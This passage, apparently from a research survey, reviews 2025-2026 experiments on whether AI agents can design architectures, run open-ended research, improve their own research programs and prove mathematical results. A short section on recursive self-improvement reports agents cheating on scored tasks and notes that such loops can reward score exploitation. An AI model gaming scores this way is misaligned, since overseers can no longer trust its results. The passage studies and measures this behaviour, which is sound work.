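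ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of its designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art at that size. They then trained the best five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. DeltaNet averaged 51.04% accuracy across 14 tests. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet, and ASI-ARCH's best design scored 0.97 points higher.

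A gain of one point is small for these tests. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison, so differences of this size may be partly noise. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that guided the search but only 0.25 on the six new ones. The five new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet on the same hardware, so some or all of the gain may disappear when measured by computing power saved.

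The models were also small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest runs used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundredth of the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used for notable models in 2023. Someone would have to train the 105 designs at many sizes to find out whether any design's lead grows with computing power, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did.

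The designs contain nothing as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37, although the group first presented the work as an "AlphaGo moment". All five finalists combine two old ideas, sending information along several parallel paths and using learned gates to control how much each path contributes. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas in each design by origin. In the top 105 designs, it traced 48.6% of the ideas to the human literature and 44.8% to the system's own experiments, and it classed 6.6% as original. The original share was 10.4% in the other designs, so the more original designs tended to do worse.

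This doesn't settle much about invention, though, because the transformer borrowed parts from earlier work and would probably have scored low on originality too. The transformer was a bigger advance because it dropped recurrence, the basic method of its predecessors. ASI-ARCH added components to DeltaNet but kept DeltaNet's basic method, so its results are on the second rung of the ladder, a new component.

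Some of the system's findings carried over to other designs. The system turned them into general rules and applied those to three other architectures, each with 340 million weights. GLA, which resembles DeltaNet, gained 2.05 points, Mamba2 gained 0.35, and the third gained 0.14.

### How much people still decide

ASI-ARCH needed people to choose the starting design, the library and the tests. Other systems leave different parts of the job to the language model, so comparing them shows how much human input is necessary.

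*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI. Genesys starts with five human designs, including a transformer and Mamba2, and has a library of 297 papers. It designs new versions of a block, the piece of code that a language model repeats in each layer. People fixed the block's form, and each new block must accept and return data of the same shape. Genesys changes one unit of an existing block in 75% of cases, combines units from two blocks in 20%, and writes a block from scratch in 5%.

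Genesys writes each block one unit at a time and keeps every unit that passes its checks. If a block has ten units and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will write a whole correct block in one go about once in 35 attempts. Writing and checking the units separately takes about 14 single-unit attempts. With all its checks, Genesys produced valid code for 92% of its proposals.

Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of Genesys to see which ones mattered. Over the first 300 designs, the full system raised the average score by 4.1 points, compared with 3.4 without access to the literature and 2.2 without experimental results to guide its choices. When it could build only on the five original designs, and not on its own, it gained almost nothing. Because Genesys stored its earlier results in a database, it could make progress by building on them, which sceptics say a model with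 fixed weights cannot do.

Cheng and colleagues trained 1,062 new designs from Genesys, most of them with 14 million weights, then scaled the best five up to 350 million. The best one averaged 61.81% on nine tests, almost the same as the transformer's 61.78%. The other four did worse than the transformer.

AgentNAS, from Jeong and colleagues in South Korea, returns to searching a menu of options, but has a language model write the menu. The model first designs a complete network for a task, then divides it into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows for as many as 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. A classical search then chooses among them. People supply the data, the score and a budget, and on some tasks they don't say what the data represent. AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which included recognising sounds and predicting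 the winner of a chess game from the position.

The language model found good networks quickly but soon stopped improving, and on several tasks the classical search went on to find better ones. As with DARTS, the quality of the menu mattered much more than the search rule. On one image task, 160 random choices from the model's menu led to an error rate of 11%, while 1,000 random choices from a general menu written by people led to 69%. But any menu limits what the search can find, whoever writes it. On a fluid-flow problem, all the alternatives one model wrote for the most important slots contained the same operation, so the search had no real choice there.

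In EvoTreeNAD, built by Yu and colleagues, language models write whole networks without a starting design or a menu of options chosen by people. People still set the task, data, score and training procedure. The system produces complete architectures, the third rung of the ladder, but a different architecture is not necessarily better. Its best network had an error rate of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.08% for a 2019 search over a human menu.

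| System | What people fix | What the language model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | Starting design, library, tests | New versions of one layer | 0.97 points above DeltaNet |
| Genesys | Form of a block, five starting designs, library, tests | Units of a block, occasionally a whole one | Level with the transformer |
| AgentNAS | Data, score, budget | A network, then a menu of alternatives | Best on 11 of 17 tasks |
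| EvoTreeNAD | Data, score, training procedure | Whole networks | 2.05% error on CIFAR-10 |

People can evidently leave out the menu of options and the starting design with little harm to the results. They may not need to choose the system's reading material either. When Xu and colleagues had an AI research tool compile ASI-ARCH's library, a short search did about as well as it did with the library compiled by people. In all four systems, though, people still chose the problem and defined success.

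### One agent, ten weeks, a hundred ideas

These systems each split the work between several specialised programs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin gave all the work to one general-purpose agent and kept a record of everything it did. Over ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours, the agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time. For each idea it wrote down its reasons, changed the code or settings, submitted a training run and recorded the result.

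The agent's task was to improve an unusual image network. Image networks represent a picture as a stack of channels, each recording where some feature, such as an edge, appears. Most vision transformers use attention to compare different places in the picture. The researchers required the agent's network to compare whole channels instead, with no attention between places, so that the agent could not simply copy a well-known design.

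Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 points. The agent's first idea, adding a small ordinary network after each attention operation, accounted for 21.41 of those points, or about 80%. This network has been a standard part of every transformer since 2017, but the starting design lacked it. If the researchers had started with a normal transformer layer, the same agent would have looked far less productive.

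The agent's next dozen ideas brought smaller gains. Of the 29 after that, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. The agent kept adjusting settings and did not recognise that it had run out of useful settings to adjust. The researchers then gave it access to papers and code libraries, explicitly allowed it to change the code, and told it to cite a source for each idea or say that it had none. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy increased from 95.10% to 96.59%.

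The underlying model was the same before and after, so its abilities can't explain the recovery. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they can't tell whether the papers, the permission or the new instructions helped most. The agent's ideas also did not become more valuable on average. Excluding the first one, successful ideas gained 0.29 points each before the change and 0.19 after.

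The agent then moved on to harder image datasets. Some training settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 made results worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the agent kept them until a person told it to recheck them. Before the agent moved to ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the researchers demanded bolder ideas and listed five possible directions. The agent tried a version of all five, but only two of its 18 ideas on ImageNet worked, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%.

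### Why the agent stayed close to home

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this caution on their own rules. The agent had to keep a change if it improved the score and undo it if it did not. If x is the current design, x′ is the changed one and S is the score, then

xₜ₊₁ = x′ if S(x′) > S(xₜ), and otherwise xₜ₊₁ = xₜ

A search that keeps a change only if it improves the score is called greedy hill-climbing, because it can get stuck like a walker who only steps uphill and ends up on a low hill. It rejects any two changes that work only together, because neither improves the score alone. Turning an LSTM into a transformer, for example, requires both removing recurrence and adding patterns that mark each token's position. Without recurrence or a substitute for it, an LSTM loses track of word order, and position patterns do little for a network that already reads in order. A program that tested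 these two changes separately would probably have rejected both.

This is the trap of deceptive objectives again, and in this case the experimenters built it into the procedure. EvoTreeNAD avoids part of it by keeping every design, including the failures, in a family tree. Each design's value depends on its descendants as well as on itself:

V(s) = the average score of the best fraction τ of s and all its descendants

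The search can therefore do more work later on a mediocre design whose descendants turn out well. A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 used the same language model with different rules for using its ideas. Three runs with this rule averaged 97.25% accuracy and three greedy runs averaged 96.77%, a difference of about half a point. The worst run with the tree beat the best greedy run.

The Dublin agent was also cautious when it didn't have to be. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes for several turns, even when the instructions allowed another bold one. Near the end it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on its existing design. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers. Human researchers have these habits too, but companies can change an agent's habits through training and have an obvious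 reason to do so.

Some of the agent's findings matched published ones, including that deeper networks beat wider ones with the same number of weights, and that removing the small ordinary networks does harm. Its most interesting result was that one attention head worked better than several, whereas several usually work better in ordinary attention. The agent tried several heads twice, found them worse both times, and kept a single head. It suggested that splitting up a channel leaves each head with too little of the picture to compare.

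Safdar and Saadeldin point out that researchers working on channel attention had already settled on a single head for the same reason. The agent did not look this up, but the earlier work may have been in the model's training data. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether the agent reasoned its way to these findings or partly recalled them. The experiment does show that the agent followed its measurements when they contradicted the usual advice, which weakens Wolf's picture of AI systems as obedient students. It supports few other conclusions, because it consisted of one run on one problem, with no human researcher working under the same rules for comparison.

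### Racing to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison between automated searches and human work. It is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record comes with its code and an explanation, so it is unusually easy to trace where the ideas came from.

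Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. Methods imported directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas that contributors invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. Easy and moderately difficult changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes added a further factor of only about 1.5. Invention became more common as the supply of ready-made ideas ran low. Only one of the first 20 records depended on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

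That one early invention was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). Developers later used it to train large Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon changes how a network learns, not its architecture, so it belongs alongside a new component on the ladder. It is probably much more valuable to large models than its small share of the speedrun's gains suggests.

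AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records, all four set since late 2025. One agent merged several calculations into a single step, and another improved how the chips read from memory. A third adjusted the training of some connections between layers. The fourth, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and began training with shorter texts. It also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four contributions was a deep or new idea, and they belong on the lowest rung or just above it.

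Four records are too few to prove that agents are less inventive than people. If a third of recent records contain a new idea, four picked at random would contain none about 20% of the time. Each agent also had a human partner, and nobody has published how many attempts failed.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a more direct test. For two weeks in the spring, the company let two agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, work on a version of the contest in which entrants may change little besides the optimiser. Entrants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

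The agents did this mainly by combining other people's methods. They read the contest's public submissions, and the Claude agent came to rely on a variant of Muon that a human contributor had published during the experiment. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Both agents wrote many proposals, but neither improved on the starting point. The company also noticed poor judgement, such as testing a new optimiser without adjusting the learning rate, which may have led the agents to discard some good ideas.

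This failure is the clearest evidence for the sceptics in any of these experiments, since it separates new ideas from recombined ones. It is still fairly weak evidence, because people had already worked on this small problem for a long time, and most human contributors would also fail without using known ideas.

Newer models do better on the same contest, though the human record has moved too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in almost nine days and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The figures imply that the record was then about 2,600 steps. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 had closed 8%. Agents are therefore improving quickly at this work, but a good result can come entirely from combining known methods.

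Anyone with a single graphics chip can now run a loop of this kind. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, describes how an agent changes the training program, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if it helps. This is the Dublin rule again, with the same blind spots, and the five-minute limit also favours changes that help early in training. Fortune (2026) points out that the agent works on a different and much less capable model, so its discoveries don't improve the agent itself, although some commentators saw the beginnings of recursive self-improvement in the program.

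### Changing a network while it learns

All of these searches fix a design, train it and then look at the result. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside the training run. It reads the network's internal activity, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the optimiser or the architecture before training continues. The agent itself devised one of its main instruments, which estimates where the network has an unmet need.

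Its most unusual changes are "code layers", short programs that it writes and inserts between the network's ordinary layers. Gradient descent then trains the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each program. This is a form of neurosymbolic integration in which an AI system decides where the programs go and what they do. It shows that an agent can create a small version of the neurosymbolic combination that some sceptics say only people can invent. It is not the general conductor that Marcus's side is waiting for, because an outside agent writes each program to address a particular weakness.

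In one experiment, doubleAI trained a transformer on classical algorithms such as sorting. The transformer did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on and badly on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. Code should be good at fixing this kind of failure, because a program applies the same rule at every size. These algorithms are also an easy case, since programmers have known how to write them for decades. For most of what a language model does, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, nobody can write down the rule the network has missed.

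The company also let a model improve itself, which Karpathy's agent did not do. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from China, added a code layer that reads the model's internal activity, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model by directly editing 0.016% of its weights, without changing the architecture.

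DeepSeek's layer is a new component in an existing transformer, so it belongs on the second rung with most of ASI-ARCH's designs. Recursive self-improvement would also require the improved model to be better at designing the next layer, which a higher score in a mathematics contest doesn't establish. doubleAI expects models to redesign themselves "with people setting only the goal and the rules". But a new paradigm may have no score at first, so setting the goal could be the hardest part of the research.

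## Can AI agents do research when no score tells them they are right?

Every search in the previous section had a number to improve, such as a loss or a count of training steps. An agent can then try ten thousand changes and keep those that help, even without knowing why they help. Researchers call such a problem a verifiable task because a program can score the result.

A paradigm-level idea usually becomes a verifiable task only at the end. In the last weeks of the project, the Transformer team could check each variation against a BLEU score. But years earlier Uszkoreit had to decide whether self-attention was worth pursuing, and the team later had to decide how to interpret its first models, which did no better than LSTMs. No program could have checked whether those decisions were right at the time.

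Doing well on benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended research, because people pick benchmark tasks that are easy to score. Each task comes with a question already chosen and a quick test that gives a clear answer. In open-ended research, an agent has to choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and notice when to give up an approach instead of adjusting it again. Companies can also train models directly on scored tasks, so abilities that those tasks don't require may lag. Several groups tried to measure that lag in 2026.

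### Ideas and papers from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing for a blind comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) recounts a 2025 follow-up in which researchers carried out ideas from the first study and the model's advantage disappeared. An idea can look novel because people had good reasons not to try it. The model is long out of date, but the result is still a reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas.

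Also in 2025, Sakana AI had a system called AI Scientist-v2 run experiments and write whole papers about them. Three papers went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review is a weak test of research ability. NeurIPS, another major conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so somebody could submit many and report only the successes. If each paper had a one in ten chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.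 Sakana AI reported all three of its submissions, so selective reporting is less of a concern for its result, but one workshop paper is still little evidence that a system can do good research reliably.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open-ended questions, expert graders, and answers that no model could have looked up. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation.

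They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records, and how to detect when such a model becomes less accurate on new data if nobody knows the correct answers yet.

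Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPUs for experiments and full web access, and it could send its drafts to AI reviewers.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the personality paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections. But they found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and much like their own first ideas. The agents also did nearly all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

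The logs showed five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked ones, and dropped an idea when it failed there. After a few warning signals had failed, the tables agent concluded that nothing inside the model could provide one. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".
2. They met criticism with caveats instead of new ideas. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by claiming less.
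3. They never went back to the start. The tables agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper about why they had failed.
4. They had little sense of time or money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent.
5. They lost track of their instructions as the week went on. For example, both papers ran past the nine-page limit.

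Kirgis and colleagues also gave the tables question to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Like the earlier agents, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It did find and use a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

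If AI systems could judge research reliably, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and open-ended research would become close to a verifiable task. The AI reviewers consistently rejected the two papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. One outside AI reviewer had also recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

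These runs are the most direct evidence that agents fail at open-ended AI research, but two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been hard to please. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days for comparison. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A more sympathetic grader might have scored the papers higher, but probably still wouldn't have accepted them.

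Some members of the team blame the failures on a lack of creativity, and others blame faulty reasoning. The difference matters for the sceptical argument because developers can probably train an agent to try an idea on a larger dataset before dropping it, but it is less clear how they would train one to have a better idea after the first six have failed.

Both models are now out of date. The team planned runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and even stronger models have come out since.

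### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

A newer model did far better on a narrower test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is one part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn made up eight AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the model under test can't do well just by being a better programmer.

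Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same rules, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. If s is the lower of the two final scores, and C(s) is the chip time needed to reach it, the model's result is

multiplier = C(s) for the expert / C(s) for the model

For example, if the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

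Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, got only 0.84, so it had not surpassed the best experts even at this more limited kind of research.

The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a result, and it has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not quickened. A model that finds an expert's answer in half the time saves a lot of computing power, but it may not find a better answer.

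People had also chosen the problem, the data, the score and the budget in advance. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little random noise. Research on the largest models uses thousands of chips, and its results can take weeks to arrive and can be hard to interpret.

Models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations showed a similar weakness by abandoning ideas after tests too small to be conclusive.

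Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a language model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. Some submissions only tuned a known recipe, others combined known components, and a smaller number changed a component. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. This isn't strong support for the sceptics, because the human experts invented nothing either. They combined known components in 72% of their submissions and modified one in 8%. Evidently nobody needs to invent anything to do well on a small problem in 40 hours, so the test can't show whether models are able to.

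### When the agent has to build its own test

On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program and told the models only that a score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

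The models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5 often built them from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Newer models therefore seem better at working out what a good measure would be, an ability that open-ended research requires.

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do research without a score to check their work against. It gave each of nine agents three hours and up to $200 to build an exam for language models. A good exam would rank 13 models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks do. The best exam ordered about 75% of the model pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and because the benchmarks disagree with one another, no exam could be expected to do better than 91%. An exam of 120 public questions,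 drawn at random from sources that people had chosen, got 68%.

Agents can thus build a fairly useful test of an ability that people already know how to measure. For an ability that nobody tests yet, such as learning a job over a year, the agent would have no established benchmark to check its test against.

### Choosing the question

Kanke tested an earlier step, in which the agent decides what to investigate. Six models, working either alone or as a team of several copies, read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments for each. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three language models judged the results.

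The judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. Most of the rest built on the paper or checked one of its claims. On one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, both alone and in teams. But two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, came up with two thirds of the less obvious ideas.

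The agents were also poor at telling which of their own ideas was best. An agent's top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment it had written down first worked about as well. The agents predicted their results no more accurately than a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals.

Language models made all these judgements, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison. People might not have proposed many more new directions, since most published papers also build on earlier ones in fairly obvious ways.

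Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares models with people at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. It contains 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* objected that the researchers who set the answers had discussed and revised their ratings, while the models had no chance to do so. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so a model's failure to match them is weak evidence that it judges research poorly.

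One result is more favourable to AI. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared proposals for the next step in real research sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, while Claude Mythos's was better in 60%. This suggests that models already have decent judgement within a project. Picking the project is a different decision, and a next step can be good even if the project is a dead end.

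### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. It divides AI research into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by kind of work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. The company says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

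The same seems true elsewhere. METR, which evaluates AI risks, assessed agents inside four leading laboratories in early 2026. According to Kanke, it saw no sign that agents were choosing the research direction or deciding on spending at any of the four.

However, the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of its influence. A one-sentence decision may redirect a project and lead to thousands of lines of code. Researchers may also keep doing the planning themselves, even if an agent could do it, because they enjoy it or are responsible for the results.

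OpenAI published new estimates in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help had risen sharply since March:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. In September, OpenAI reported that humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

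Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models. Engineers can test such code fairly easily, so whether a task has a score does not fully explain whether agents succeed at it.

None of these figures shows an agent choosing a research programme. But they weaken the third step of the sceptical argument, because if agents do much of the remaining work, a laboratory may be able to test an unusual idea in days instead of months, even if overall progress has not yet sped up.

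### Agents that rewrite their own programs

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an outer agent tries to improve a research agent's program. This program surrounds a language model and controls which attempt the agent builds on, what it remembers and which result it submits. In each round, the outer agent proposes a change, and the changed agent works on a set of scored tasks with a fixed budget. The change stays only if the average score on hidden data rises.

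In eight days, the system tried 99 changes and kept seven, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. The system's final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

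On a separate set of tasks, the rate of cheating by agents from this loop fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. A loop of this kind could encourage cheating, because a change that exploits the score looks like an improvement. Hiding the data used for the final score probably helped reduce cheating.

The language models stayed the same throughout, so the gains came entirely from the program around them. When one of the improved agents took over proposing changes, Srikanth and colleagues could not clearly distinguish its performance from the human-built agent's. The experiment therefore hasn't established that the improvement is recursive.

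The loop also needs a score at every step. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar without a score when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their research agents' set-up after the pilot runs. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single result and changed rules throughout the set-up, but none of the changes seemed to fix the underlying problems. Each pilot run had taken days and produced a paper that people had to judge, so Fable 5 could not try 99 versions and keep the best.

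## Do AI's mathematical proofs show that it can form new concepts?

Mathematics, unlike open-ended research, has a reliable way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and these results are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI cannot have original ideas. Several experts who studied the proofs credit the systems with new ideas. It is much less clear whether AI can build a new theory or judge which problems matter, and a new paradigm may require both.

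### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. A circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 grid points, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 one unit from the centre. Replacing 65 with a number that is the sum of two squares in more ways gives more pairs, and Erdős used this to reach about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

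In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and its contributors' opinions of it. In the paper's worked example ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any such ε refutes the conjecture.

The points of a grid correspond to the numbers a + b√−1, where a and b are whole numbers. There are many larger number systems of this kind, in which each element takes more than two whole numbers to specify. The number required is called the system's degree. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that taking more and more points from any one larger system only gives Erdős's result again, so anyone who tried this obvious way to improve on it would have seen little reason to continue. The model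 instead used a sequence of systems of ever higher degree and kept the size of the numbers within a fixed limit. Number theorists had known how to construct such sequences since the 1960s.

The model produced the proof in one attempt, and people then helped improve the write-up. Arul Shankar concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom considered the construction a natural extension of Erdős's, at least in hindsight, and noted that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of raising the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but without that proof nobody would have had a reason to assemble them.

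Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without the hints, an expert could try every possible list. There are 2ᵏ possible lists of k bits, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. A machine could therefore find a proof that needs only a short list by trying many possibilities. Gowers guesses that the list for this proof is fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and let the degree grow.

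In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access later arrived at the same central idea. The agents took 15 rounds of exploration, passing partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence of originality than OpenAI's result. But like Genesys, the agents made progress by building on their own stored results.

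### The Jacobian conjecture and minimum spanning trees

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials, such as x² + 3y. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the function. The counterexample is a set of three polynomials in three variables. Its determinant is a nonzero constant, but two different inputs give the same output.

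Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X in July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They say Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the polynomials in the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

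Fable didn't explain why these polynomials work. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that a few simple properties account for which terms appear, but they can't explain the coefficients. Fable clearly found something people had missed, but so far it has given them little that could be called a new concept.

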